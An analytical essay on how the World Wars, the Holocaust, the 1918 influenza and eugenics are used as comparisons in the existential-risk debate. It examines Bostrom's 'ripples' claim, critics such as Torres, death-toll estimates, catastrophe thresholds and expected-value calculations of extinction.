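# Past atrocities in the debate on existential risk: the World Wars, the Holocaust and eugenics as comparisons

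## What is compared, and for what purpose

People who write about the risk of human extinction often compare it with the worst events of the past, above all the two World Wars and the Holocaust. Their critics draw on the same history and add eugenics to it. The best-known example is *Existential Risks* (2002), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed dangers that humanity has lived with, from car accidents and Chernobyl to both World Wars and influenza epidemics. He wrote that even the worst of these catastrophes were "mere ripples" for humankind as a whole. He argued that people learned to cope with such disasters by trial and error, which cannot prepare them for extinction because nobody would survive to learn from it.

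Nineteen years later, Émile P. Torres attacked Bostrom's "ripples" phrase in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs. Torres, a philosopher who had spent some months as a visiting scholar at a Cambridge centre for research on existential risk, argued that the phrase trivialised past atrocities and gave people an excuse to dismiss future ones. Torres was writing about climate change, whose victims would also count as ripples by the same standard. Torres also treated the Holocaust as part of Bostrom's list. Bostrom does not name it there, but he does name the Second World War, during which it happened.

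The dispute is about more than whether extinction would be bigger. Beard and Torres (2024) take the title of their history of existential risk research, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, from Bostrom's sentence, and they begin by granting that present dangers could dwarf every past tragedy.

Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of this definition covers futures in which humanity survives, for example under a world tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity could recover, so the term also covers the World Wars.

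Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the main one. People can fear human extinction without being longtermists, because it would kill everyone now alive. Beard and Torres remark that every mainstream ethical theory seems to treat causing extinction as a profound wrong, though most give that wrong less weight than traditional utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total wellbeing they produce.

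An atrocity is great harm that people inflict on other people by culpable action, such as genocide, so earthquakes and influenza epidemics are not atrocities. Bostrom's list groups atrocities with accidents and diseases, which is not a problem if the only question is how much harm they did. Much of the later argument is about whether anything besides the amount of harm matters.

The debate involves only a few writers. Derek Parfit, an Oxford moral philosopher who died in 2017, argued in the 1980s that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of people. Bostrom founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2005, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked there, brought the case for taking existential risk seriously to a wider public in *The Precipice* (2020). Torres has become the most persistent critic. Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, have argued that longtermism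 and several related movements have their roots in eugenics. *Calamity Theory* (2021), by the humanities scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods, consists of three critiques of existential-risk thinking.

### The events and their death tolls

None of the totals is exact. For the First World War, the military death toll is more reliable than the civilian one. The historian Antoine Prost, in 1914-1918-online's *War Losses* (2014), an encyclopedia article, lists three earlier military totals of between 9.2 and 9.5 million alongside his own of just over 10 million. Even these involve a lot of guesswork, because armies wanted to know how many men could still fight, and their counts of the "missing" mixed the dead with prisoners and patients in distant hospitals. No office registered civilians' war-related deaths, and Prost calls the usual figures "but suppositions". A companion article, 1914-1918-online's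 *War Losses (Germany)* (2014), relies on the historian Rüdiger Overmans, who counted 9 million combat deaths and 6 million civilian ones. Piesing (2026), a journalist writing for History.com, puts the whole toll at roughly 20 million.

Influenza complicates these figures because the 1918 pandemic began during the war and outlasted it. Prost counts soldiers who died of it in uniform, about 32,000 in the French army. He leaves out civilians who died of it in countries where medical care stayed normal, because he thinks they would have caught it anyway. He says most estimates of civilian losses include these deaths. Adding a total for the war to one for the influenza therefore risks counting the same people twice.

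Estimates of deaths from the influenza, collected in Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020), differ by a factor of almost six. Patterson and Pyle (1991) put the toll between 24.7 and 39.3 million. Johnson and Mueller, in *Updating the accounts* (2002), settled on about 50 million and warned that the real toll could be double that. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues (2018) concluded that earlier estimates were too high and arrived at 17.4 million.

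Piesing puts the death toll of the Second World War at 60 to 80 million, including deaths from genocide, famine and disease. The lower figure matches *Worldwide Deaths in World War II*, a table from the National WWII Museum in the United States, which lists 15 million battle deaths and 45 million civilian deaths. The museum warns that estimates vary widely, and says civilian deaths in China alone might exceed 50 million, more than its civilian figure for the entire world.

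The Holocaust was the systematic murder of six million European Jews by Nazi Germany with its allies and collaborators. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* attributes about 2.7 million of the deaths to five killing centres, about 2 million to mass shootings and related massacres, 800,000 to a million to ghettos and camps, and at least 250,000 to violence elsewhere. Bard's *Documenting Numbers of Victims of the Holocaust & Nazi Persecution* reports historians' totals from Raul Hilberg's 5.1 million to 6.2 million, the top of Wolfgang Benz's range. The museum counts other victims of Nazi murder separately, including around 3.3 million Soviet prisoners of war, around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles and at least 250,000 disabled people in institutions.

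The table gives deaths as shares of the world population, using 1.83 billion for 1918, from Our World in Data, and 2.28 billion for 1939, from a spreadsheet on past atrocities by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser.

| Event | Deaths | Share of world population | Source of the death toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| First World War | 15 to 20 million | 0.8 to 1.1% | 1914-1918-online; Piesing |
| Influenza of 1918 | 17.4 to 100 million | 1 to 5.4% | Our World in Data |
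| Second World War, Holocaust included | 60 to 80 million | 2.6 to 3.5% | Piesing |
| Holocaust, Jewish victims | 5.1 to 6.2 million | 0.2 to 0.3% | Bard |

The last column of percentages depends heavily on the choice of "world" as the population. Nazi Germany and its helpers killed nearly two out of every three Jews in Europe, as the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum puts it. That fraction and the 0.3 per cent describe the same murders. Shares can also reverse a ranking: Muehlhauser has Chinggis Khan's conquests killing 37.5 million people against 66 million in the Second World War, but 9.5 per cent of humanity against 2.9. (Medieval death tolls and medieval populations are both very rough, so nobody should lean on the 9.5.)

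Eugenics was a programme rather than an event. Its supporters wanted to improve a population's heredity by influencing who had children. Governments in several countries, including the United States and Nazi Germany, forcibly sterilised people on eugenic grounds.

### Three uses of the past

A comparison of size uses a past event to show how bad another outcome would be. Bostrom's description of past catastrophes as ripples is an example. Such a comparison needs a measure of harm and a view about what makes one outcome worse than another. If the measure is deaths as a share of everyone alive, the 1918 influenza killed fewer than 6 in every hundred people even on the highest estimate, while extinction would leave no survivors.

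A comparison of cause uses a past event to predict how a later catastrophe could come about. In the same 2002 paper, Bostrom imagines two roughly equal states acquiring molecular nanotechnology, a hypothetical technology for building self-replicating machines the size of bacteria. Each state would have a strong incentive to build more weapons than the other, and an incentive to strike first in a crisis. They might foresee this and still fail to agree to stop. Bostrom's precedent is the nuclear arms race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which happened even though people had predicted it. Using this precedent is consistent with his warning, a few pages earlier, against relying on habits learned from past disasters, because that warning was about how much harm those disasters did, not about how states behave.

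A claim of descent is a claim that a present movement inherits its ideas from an earlier one. Gebru and Torres make one when they trace longtermism back to eugenics, partly through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. The link to transhumanism is easy to document. Beard and Torres describe the first wave of existential-risk research as growing out of transhumanism and utilitarianism. Bostrom's own classification supports this, since one of his four kinds of existential disaster, the "crunch", is a future in which human life continues but humanity never develops into "posthumanity". The link from transhumanism back to eugenics needs separate evidence.

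Each kind of comparison needs different evidence, and showing that an event is a good comparison for one purpose does little to show that it is good for another. The Cold War arms race ended without a nuclear exchange, which makes it nearly useless as a comparison of size but no less useful as a comparison of cause. The 1918 influenza may have killed several times as many people as the First World War, but it does not help explain why states arm against each other.

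Even if a historian proved that every founder of the field had read the eugenicists with approval, an extinction would still kill everyone and a nuclear war would be no less likely. The discovery would be a good reason to search the founders' arguments for the eugenicists' mistakes, but it would not show that the arguments contain any. Beard and Torres make a related distinction. They write that most people do not share the field's early commitment to transhumanism and to maximising total wellbeing, and that this limits its appeal without necessarily making its claims untrue.

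A movement can also be right that extinction would be the worst thing that could happen and still have ugly intellectual ancestors, or still tempt its followers into terrible acts. Torres's claim that longtermism contains the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe is a prediction about what people will do. A tactless sentence about ripples is weak evidence for that prediction. Better evidence would be cases in which people with comparable beliefs went on to kill, along with an account of how those beliefs contributed.

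### How an argument from analogy works

Any comparison of cause is an argument from analogy. A past case and a new case share certain features, and the past case also had a further feature, such as millions of deaths or failed warnings. The arguer infers that the new case will probably have that feature too. Known differences between the cases weaken this inference only if they bear on the further feature. Similarities work the same way, so one shared feature that helped to produce the outcome supports the inference more than a dozen that merely accompanied it.

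Our World in Data offers a worked example from early March 2020, when people were asking whether Covid-19 would be another 1918. In both cases a new virus was spreading from country to country. The list of differences was long:

- The 1918 virus was an influenza virus that was especially dangerous to infants and younger people, while Covid-19 is a coronavirus and appeared most lethal to the old.
- Many deaths in 1918, perhaps most, came from bacterial infections that followed the influenza, in a world without antibiotics.
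- Many governments in 1918 suppressed news of the outbreak, and much of the world's population was poor, undernourished and weakened by war.
- Aeroplanes now carry a virus in hours over distances that took steamships far longer.

Antibiotics and better nutrition are reasons to expect fewer deaths than in 1918, but air travel is a reason to expect faster spread. Our World in Data therefore advised caution in drawing lessons from 1918 and drew only a modest one, that a new pathogen can kill millions of people even in countries that have already improved their health. This proved true of Covid-19, but a forecast that assumed the death rate of 1918, or its pattern of young victims, would have been wrong.

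The same test applies to Bostrom's comparison of a nanotechnology arms race with the nuclear one. In both cases, two rivals have an incentive to outbuild each other, and people gave warning in advance. The further feature is that the nuclear race took place anyway. Nanotechnology, as Bostrom describes it, would not require the rare isotopes and large, conspicuous plants that nuclear weapons do, so an agreement to stop would be harder to police. This difference strengthens his conclusion.

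But his scenario moves from a race to a war that may destroy humanity, and the Cold War provides no evidence for that step, since the two superpowers never fought a nuclear war. He relies instead on a theoretical argument that nanotechnology would make striking first even more tempting than nuclear weapons did. He has little alternative because, as he notes, although small meteor impacts give some idea of how often a species-destroying one might come, for most of the serious existential risks "there is no precedent".

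## How the World Wars and the Holocaust are classed and counted

Just before he called past disasters ripples, Bostrom had sorted risks into a grid. One side of the grid is scope, the size of the group at risk. The other is intensity, how badly the risk would hit that group. An endurable risk is one whose damage people can recover from or find ways of coping with. A terminal risk would annihilate its targets, or cripple them so badly and irreversibly that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. (Probability is a third dimension, which he leaves off the drawing.) He gives an example for each box and marks the last one with an X:

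| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X, an existential risk |

Bostrom classes a world war fought with conventional weapons and a "Nazi-style Reich lasting for a decade" as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He puts damage to the ozone layer in the same category. He says that endurable does not mean acceptable, and that both the war and the Reich would be "extremely horrible events". The use of two atomic bombs at the end of the Second World War hardly changes its classification, since he says that even a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk.

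Bostrom also says that a war or a Reich of this kind could be a local terminal risk for persecuted ethnic groups, so one event can belong in several categories. The Second World War was global and endurable for humanity. The Holocaust was local and terminal for the Jews of Europe, like the annihilation of several American Indian nations, which is Bostrom's example of genocide, and it was personal and terminal for each person murdered.

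Part of the problem with the word "endurable" is that Bostrom defines intensity in two ways. He first describes it as how badly a risk would affect each individual in the group, and a few lines later as how badly it would affect the population as a whole. The two definitions classify a stolen car the same way, but not a world war that kills 3 per cent of humanity. Such a war is endurable only under the second definition, because the population survives it even though many individuals die.

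Bostrom revised the grid in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He renamed intensity "severity" and gave it three grades: imperceptible, endurable and crushing. A crushing harm causes death or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life. He also added two levels of scope above global: "trans-generational", for harms that last many generations, and "pan-generational", for harms to all or almost all future generations. In this version, an existential risk is both pan-generational and crushing. Probability is still the third variable.

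Genocide is still classed as local and crushing in the 2013 version. The World Wars do not appear, and the ten-year Reich is not named, but it would fit "ephemeral global tyranny", Bostrom's example of a global, crushing harm. In 2002 a harm's column depended on whether humanity could recover, whereas in 2013 it depends on what the harm does to the people who suffer it, and duration is a matter of scope. This is an improvement, if only because Nazi rule is no longer classed as endurable. A world war is still hard to place, since it crushes tens of millions of people but leaves most others with lives worth living.

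Bostrom's grid also has trouble classing a completed genocide. His "local" category covers distinct groups as well as regions, so the destruction of a people is local, but it is also permanent. Torres identified the underlying problem in 2015 in IEET's *A New Typology of Risks*, which discussed a version of the grid that Bostrom had published with the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković. Personal, local and global describe how far a harm spreads in space, while trans-generational describes how long it lasts. Because the grid puts them all on one scale, it has no separate category for a harm that is limited in space but endless in time. Separate axes for space and time would fix this, but they would not settle whether genocide belongs in the top category, as Schuster and Woods believe it does.

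### Two claims about ripples

The sentence about ripples opens with the concession that the disasters were tragic "to the people immediately affected". The next sentence contains two factual claims, either of which could be true without the other: that these disasters have not significantly affected the total amount of human suffering or happiness, and that they have not determined the long-term fate of the species.

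Headcounts easily support the claim about the total, taken as a proportion. Fabiano (2023), in *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe*, cites a demographic model on which 26.59 billion people were born between AD 1 and 1200. Eighty million deaths, the high estimate for the Second World War, come to 0.3 per cent of the births in those twelve centuries alone. But headcounts are a poor guide to suffering. A year in a death camp may contain more misery than a whole ordinary life, and a war also maims, starves and bereaves people it does not kill. Nobody has data that would settle the matter. Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution*, looked for measures of human well-being going back thousands of years and found no usable series for how people felt about their lives.

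Bostrom's claim is false if it refers to the absolute amount of human misery. The Second World War cut short tens of millions of lives, and the misery it added is no smaller because the rest of history contains so much more. The claim is defensible only if "significantly" means "as a fraction of everything", and even then it fits some items on his list better than others. It fits the Black Death, which is also on the list, less well because the plague killed something like a tenth of everyone alive.

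Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, reached a similar view of war by different reasoning. On his blog, Cold Takes, he summarised history by what had changed the average person's capabilities and well-being, and found that "many wars and power struggles barely matter". That may be true of long-run averages, but the average condition of people alive in 1950 leaves out the people whose losses are in question, those who died before 1945.

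The claim about the species' fate is true in the sense that humanity is still here and its future is still open. It is much less convincing if it means that the disasters made no difference to that future. In the same paper, Bostrom says that the first man-made existential risk was the first atomic bomb test, because some people at the time feared that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and did not know that this was impossible. He adds that the American and Soviet arsenals later created a much greater risk. The bomb was built by the Manhattan Project, a wartime programme, so on Bostrom's own account the Second World War, which he lists among the ripples, led to the first man-made existential risk.

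Bostrom's defenders could answer that physicists had discovered nuclear fission before the Second World War began, so some state would have built a bomb anyway, and perhaps the war only brought it forward by a few years. That is a reasonable guess, but Bostrom does not argue for it, and his claim about ripples depends on some such assumption.

### The population graph

Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a graph of world population over the last century. He introduces it by describing a hypothetical reader who tries to grasp how bad an existential catastrophe would be by thinking of the World Wars, the 1918 influenza or the Holocaust, and then imagining something just a bit worse. He says these calamities "scarcely register" on the graph, though a reader who looks hard can perhaps see growth slow slightly and temporarily.

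The arithmetic bears him out. Even the Second World War killed no more than about 3.5 per cent of humanity. The statistician Jacob Steinhardt, in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, gives a world population of 1.72 billion in 1907 and 1.82 billion in 1914, an increase of about 14 million people a year. From 1918 to 1939 it went from 1.86 to 2.27 billion, or nearly 20 million a year. Dividing each death toll by the yearly increase before the event gives the number of years of growth that it cancelled:

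| Event | Deaths | Equivalent in population growth |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | 15 to 20 million | 1 to 1.4 years |
| Influenza of 1918 | 17.4 to 100 million | 1.2 to 7 years |
| Second World War | 60 to 80 million | 3 to 4 years |
| Holocaust, Jewish victims | 5.1 to 6.2 million | 3 to 4 months |

The line for world population flattens a little during the Second World War but never plunges. Spread over six years, the war's deaths come to between 10 and 13 million a year. World population had been growing by nearly 20 million a year, so it could still rise despite those deaths, even if couples separated by the war had fewer children.

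A graph like this is good evidence that the population recovered, which is what Bostrom meant by "endurable" in 2002, but the speed of recovery depends on the period. Medieval populations hardly grew. Steinhardt puts the world population at 454 million in 1315 and 450 million in 1346, just before the Black Death. His figures show the world gaining about 340,000 people a year between 1545 and 1630. At that pace, replacing a tenth of the population of 1346 would take around 130 years. The population recovered quickly from the Second World War partly because it was growing fast for other reasons.

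The graph of world population does not measure how bad the deaths were. Six million fewer births would lower the line by as much as six million murders. Falling birth rates since the 1960s have held world population down far more than the Second World War did, but nobody considers them the greater disaster. The graph also doesn't show who died. The children born elsewhere in the next four months did not replace the murdered Jews of Europe or the communities they had lived in.

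Bostrom agrees that the graph is the wrong measure, at least for extinction. He writes that existential catastrophes are especially bad mainly because they "would destroy the future", rather than because they would cause a steep drop on a graph like this one. He then quotes Parfit making a similar point.

Bostrom's definition of existential risk excludes the World Wars and the Holocaust, with or without his graph of world population. Schuster and Woods leave this out in *Endgame Philosophy*, the first chapter of *Calamity Theory*, where they write that he takes the graph's rising line as "proof" that the calamities were not really existential events. He uses the graph to stop readers from picturing extinction as a somewhat larger Holocaust. Their complaint that he draws no other lesson from these events is fairer. The 2013 paper mentions the Holocaust to make a point about population size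 and doesn't explain how one part of humanity came to murder another.

### Two thresholds for a global catastrophe

The World Wars are not existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition. Whether they were global catastrophes depends on the threshold used, and researchers have set very different thresholds.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's web page on *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 essay collection edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, an event that caused 10,000 deaths or 10 billion dollars of damage would be too small to count as a global catastrophe. One that caused 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses would count, even if some region of the world escaped. Bostrom and Ćirković saw no need to choose a threshold within this thousandfold range.

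*Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) sets a far higher threshold. Its definition, as Gizmodo quotes it, covers events that would kill "approximately a tenth of the world's population, or have a comparable impact". A tenth of the world's population in 1939 was about 228 million people, roughly three to four times the number who died in the Second World War.

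| Event | At least 10 million deaths | A tenth of world population |
|---|---|---|
| First World War | Yes | No |
| Influenza of 1918 | Yes | No |
| Second World War, Holocaust included | Yes | No |
| Holocaust, Jewish victims | No, but far above 10,000 | No |
| Black Death | Yes | Probably, but uncertain |

Even counted as one event, the First World War and the 1918 influenza fall short of the higher threshold of one death in ten people. *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), an article by the journalist Robinson Meyer, reports Sebastian Farquhar's remark that the two may have been one catastrophe. Together they killed about 6 per cent of humanity. People who use the higher threshold do not always apply it consistently. A HuffPost piece about the 2016 report gives the influenza, with a toll of up to one person in twenty, as an example of a global catastrophe, and then defines such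 catastrophes as events that might kill one in ten. The phrase "comparable impact" allows the influenza to be included, but it also allows the Second World War to be included.

The Black Death is the only event in the table that may have killed a tenth of the world's population, and whether it did depends on deaths in Asia, for which there are almost no records. Fabiano calculates that if a third of Europeans died, that was 5.5 per cent of the world. The same death rate across the Middle East and North Africa adds 1.5 per cent, for a total of 7. He reaches 10 only by supposing that the plague also struck China at half the European rate, which adds another 3. A review by Muehlhauser that Fabiano cites gives a range of 5 to 15 per cent, and the low end assumes that nobody in Asia died of it. Steinhardt, who took his tolls from Wikipedia, gives 27 per cent, but Fabiano found that Wikipedia's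 figures for such disasters tend to be too high.

The gap between the two thresholds also widens as the world's population grows. Ten million people were over 2 per cent of humanity in 1346 and are little more than 0.1 per cent today. A tenth of humanity was 45 million people then and is more than 800 million now. Choosing a threshold therefore means choosing whether to measure catastrophes by absolute numbers or by share of humanity.

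The Holocaust is not a separate event under either threshold, except in so far as it falls in the gap that Bostrom and Ćirković left open. Steinhardt leaves genocides off his list of catastrophes because many of them took place during wars and their victims are already counted in those wars' death tolls. This is a sound method for estimating how often a given share of humanity dies, but it leaves the Holocaust out of his table, which is therefore not a list of the worst events in history.

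### Ranking atrocities by number and by share

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), his book on the long-run decline of violence, the psychologist Steven Pinker made explicit the choice between counting deaths and measuring them as a share of world population. He took most of his death tolls from Matthew White, a librarian who compiles figures for history's deadliest episodes, and scaled each toll to the world population of the mid-twentieth century. His toll for the An Lushan revolt, a general's rebellion against China's Tang dynasty between 755 and 763, is 36 million. World population was about 12 times as large in the mid-twentieth century, so the revolt becomes the equivalent of 429 million deaths.

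| Event | Deaths (millions) | Rank | Mid-20th-century equivalent (millions) | Adjusted rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 55 | 1 | 55 | 9 |
| Mao Zedong (mostly famine) | 40 | 2 | 40 | 11 |
| Mongol conquests | 40 | 3 | 278 | 2 |
| An Lushan revolt | 36 | 4 | 429 | 1 |
| Fall of the Ming dynasty | 25 | 5 | 112 | 4 |
| Taiping Rebellion | 20 | 6 | 40 | 10 |
| Annihilation of the American Indians | 20 | 7 | 92 | 7 |
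| Josef Stalin | 20 | 8 | 20 | 15 |
| Middle Eastern slave trade | 19 | 9 | 132 | 3 |

*Ranking Historic Atrocities* (2016) reproduces the adjusted top ten, which also includes the fall of Rome (105 million), Tamerlane's conquests (100 million) and the Atlantic slave trade (83 million). *The darker angels of our nature* (2022) quotes Pinker's summary that "only one of the 20th century's atrocities even makes the top ten". The Second World War would stay ninth even with a toll of 80 million.

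The An Lushan Revolt's first place is much less secure. The figure of 36 million is the difference between Tang censuses taken before and after the revolt. The government had lost control of whole provinces and could no longer count the people there, so many of the missing were probably still alive. White's own book puts the deaths at about 6 per cent of humanity, according to a New York Times summary quoted in *Human brutality timeline* (2011), whereas Pinker's figure implies about a sixth. Steinhardt uses 13 million deaths, or 4.6 per cent. Pinker's conversion would turn that into about 155 million, which would put the revolt second, well behind the Mongols. By Steinhardt's shares, it still ranks above the Second World War, but only by 4.6 per cent to 3.1.

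Other objections concern the list itself. A critic in *Violence down, claims Pinker the thinker* (2011), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, asks how anyone could reasonably estimate deaths in the seventh and eighth centuries when scholars took so long to agree even on well-documented modern cases. The critic also notes that the categories overlap, since about 3 million deaths may be counted under both Stalin and the Second World War. The time spans also differ greatly.

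The objection about duration is a serious one. The Middle Eastern slave trade ranks third with 132 million adjusted deaths, but these are spread over some twelve centuries, or about 110,000 a year. The Second World War killed about 9 million a year, more than eighty times as many. It is also unclear which year's population to use in scaling an event that lasted from the seventh century to the nineteenth. Steinhardt avoids the problem by listing events that lasted less than a decade separately, and on that list the Second World War is the second deadliest war, after the An Lushan revolt. Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities*, instead converted White's tolls into deaths per 100,000 people per year for each century. He had earlier remarked on the GiveWell blog that the literature on the whole subject seemed extremely thin.

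The violence that killed the largest share of humanity may not be on any of these lists. Fabiano describes four genetic studies that point to a collapse, around 10,000 BC, in the number of men who left descendants. The main suggested cause is constant war between early settlements. The first study implies that the effective population, the part of a population that passes on its genes, fell by 20 to 25 per cent. If that fall consisted of deaths, it would exceed the share of humanity that the Black Death killed. But much of the fall may not have been deaths, because the same pattern would appear if victorious men fathered most of the children while other men survived but had none.

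Even if the data were perfect, we would still have to ask what the adjusted ranking measures. Pinker adjusts death tolls for population because he wants to know how likely a person living at a given time was to die by violence, and a rate is the right measure for that purpose. If a village of a hundred people and a city of a million each have ten murders in a year, the village is the more dangerous place to live.

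It is a mistake to read the same table as a ranking of how bad the events were. Its adjustment for world population makes one death in the An Lushan revolt count as much as twelve deaths in the 1940s, and it is hard to see why the later deaths should count for less. It also makes the badness of a massacre depend on how many uninvolved people were alive at the time. If the Americas had held twice as many people in 1942, the murders at Treblinka would have been just as bad, even though the victims would have been a smaller share of humanity.

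The share of people killed does reflect a harm that the death toll alone misses. A society that loses a third of its members also loses skills, institutions and perhaps a language, and the survivors have fewer people to rebuild with. But the relevant share is that of the community attacked, which is seldom the whole world. That community was Tang China in the An Lushan revolt and the Jews of Europe in the Holocaust. The Holocaust killed nearly two thirds of the Jews of Europe, so a ranking on this basis would place it far above the Second World War as a whole.

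Bostrom's argument does not need proportional counting, and his assumptions weigh against it. In the 2013 paper he assumes that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that a life's value does not depend on when the person lives. On those assumptions, a death in 756 is as bad as a similar death in 1943, and the Second World War is the worst event on White's list because it has the largest death toll. The share of humanity that a disaster kills matters separately, because it affects whether the survivors can recover.

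## Why human extinction is ranked above every past catastrophe

Most writers on extinction start from a thought experiment that also depends on whether survivors can recover. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in a passage that Bostrom quotes at length, Parfit compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Hardly anyone disputes that each is worse than the one before, but Parfit asked which difference is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war, but he believed that the difference between that war and extinction was far greater. He argued that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1 per cent could destroy almost all of civilised history.

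Counting the dead gives the opposite answer. Roughly 8.3 billion people are alive today. If the Second World War killed 70 million, the middle of Piesing's range, then a war that killed 99 per cent of humanity would kill as many people as about 117 Second World Wars. Killing the last 1 per cent, or 83 million people, would add about one more. Anyone who agrees with Parfit has to think that this last one is worse than the other 117 together, for some reason other than the number of people it kills.

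Parfit's answer also depends on the survivors of the 99 per cent war being able to rebuild. If they had a 60 per cent chance of never doing so, that war would already cause most of the expected loss of humanity's future. The gap between peace and the 99 per cent war would then be larger than the gap between that war and extinction, even for someone who cares about the future as much as Parfit did.

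### Going extinct and being extinct

Torres distinguishes between going extinct and being extinct in *The ethics of human extinction*, an essay for Aeon. Going extinct is the process by which humanity ends, including any death and suffering it involves. Being extinct is the state afterwards, in which there are no people. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct in a catastrophe would be terrible, but they disagree about whether being extinct is a further loss.

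To isolate the disagreement, Torres imagines two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion. A disaster kills exactly 10 billion people in each, so humanity goes extinct only in the smaller one. On a further-loss view, such as Parfit's, the disaster in the smaller world is much worse. Torres holds an "equivalence view" (Torres's term), on which the two disasters are equally bad because extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about. On this view, there would be nothing bad about humanity dying out if everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody suffered from the decision.

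In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen explains why many people find the equivalence view incomplete. Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time. The difference seems to be that other people will outlive them, and a theory of extinction has to explain why that matters.

Extinction ranks above every past catastrophe whether or not one counts any loss beyond the deaths themselves. Killing everyone now alive would cause about 120 times as many deaths as the Second World War, even without counting future people. If harms are weighted by their probability, a 1 in 120 chance of extinction is as bad as a Second World War that is certain to happen. People who count a further loss rank extinction even higher, and the dispute is over how much higher.

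### A billion people for a billion years

Bostrom's 2013 paper contains the standard calculation. Following Parfit, he supposes that the Earth remains habitable for a billion years, and that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That makes 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives (ten thousand trillion) of 100 years each. Losing them would be equivalent to about 143 million times the death toll of the Second World War.

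He then considers reducing the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8. Multiplied by 10^16 lives, this reduction is worth 100 million lives in expectation, more than preventing the Second World War would have saved. If only the deaths of people now alive count, it is worth 83 lives.

Bostrom also gives much larger numbers. If future minds run mainly on computers, he puts the lower bound at 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate a 1 per cent chance of being right and values cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives (10^20). His own inputs give 10^30 lives, which is ten billion times more. The error understates his case, but it also shows how hard it is to check numbers of this size by intuition.

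The sum of 10^16 lives relies on Bostrom's simplifying assumptions that the value of lives can be added together and that it does not matter when they are lived. He also assumes that lives usually have positive value and that a possible future life counts as much as an existing person's life. The sum also depends on extinction being permanent and on the future otherwise containing all those lives.

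The premise that lives matter equally whenever they are lived is the easiest to defend. Economists often discount future benefits, and at a rate of 1 per cent a year, an endless future with a steady population would be worth only about as much as one present century. But somebody in 1443 who applied that rate to deaths would have treated the murder of six million Jews five centuries later as equivalent to about 41,000 deaths in 1443. It is hard to believe that the victims mattered less because they lived later. A better reason to give distant centuries less weight is that humanity may be extinct by then.

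As for permanence, Bostrom concedes that another intelligent species might evolve after humans. He thinks this is far from certain, particularly since many disasters that would kill all humans would also kill the great apes, and he adds that a successor might lack the qualities people value. Both points seem right. The weak part of the premise is the claim about what would have happened without extinction.

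### The odds of having a future

Bostrom calls 10^16 lives the expected loss, but that figure assumes humanity would otherwise last the whole billion years. An expected loss should allow for the chance that something else would have killed everyone first. In the same paper, Bostrom reports that experts typically put total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20 per cent. If the risk were 20 per cent in every century, humanity would have about one chance in 70,000 of surviving the next 5,000 years.

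Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, works out what this does to the value of the future, extending a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Let each century of human life be worth v, and let each carry the same risk r of extinction. Humanity gets through the present century with probability 1 − r, through the next one as well with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up v times each of these probabilities gives

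v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20 per cent, the future is worth 0.8/0.2, or four centuries. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999 centuries.

Thorstad's v is an amount of value, which he does not convert into a number of people. Ten billion lives a century is a reasonable round figure, since about 130 million babies are born each year, or 13 billion a century. At 20 per cent risk, the lost future is then four centuries, or 40 billion lives, equal to the deaths in about 570 Second World Wars. Adding this to the 120 for people now alive would count some lives twice, because they would live through part of the first century. If there are only a billion people a century, as Bostrom assumes, the lost future would equal 57 Second World Wars, fewer than the 120 for people now alive.

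Thorstad also tries assumptions that make the future more valuable. Later centuries might be worth more because they hold more people or better lives, so he lets a century's value grow in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, and then to the square of that number. He also considers the "time of perils" hypothesis, which he traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan. It holds that the risk is high now because humanity has acquired dangerous technology before learning to control it, but will fall to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. The table applies his formulas to extinction today, with ten billion lives in the present century.

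| What the sum assumes | Loss, in lives or their equivalent | Second World Wars |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.3 billion | about 120 |
| 20% risk in every century | 40 billion | about 570 |
| 20% risk for 20 centuries, then 0.1% | 155 billion | about 2,200 |
| 20% risk, value growing steadily | 200 billion | about 2,900 |
| 20% risk, value growing with the square of time | 1.8 trillion | about 26,000 |
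| 20% risk for two centuries, then 0.1% | 6.4 trillion | about 92,000 |
| 0.1% risk in every century | 10 trillion | about 143,000 |
| Bostrom's billion years, with survival certain | 10,000 trillion | about 143 million |

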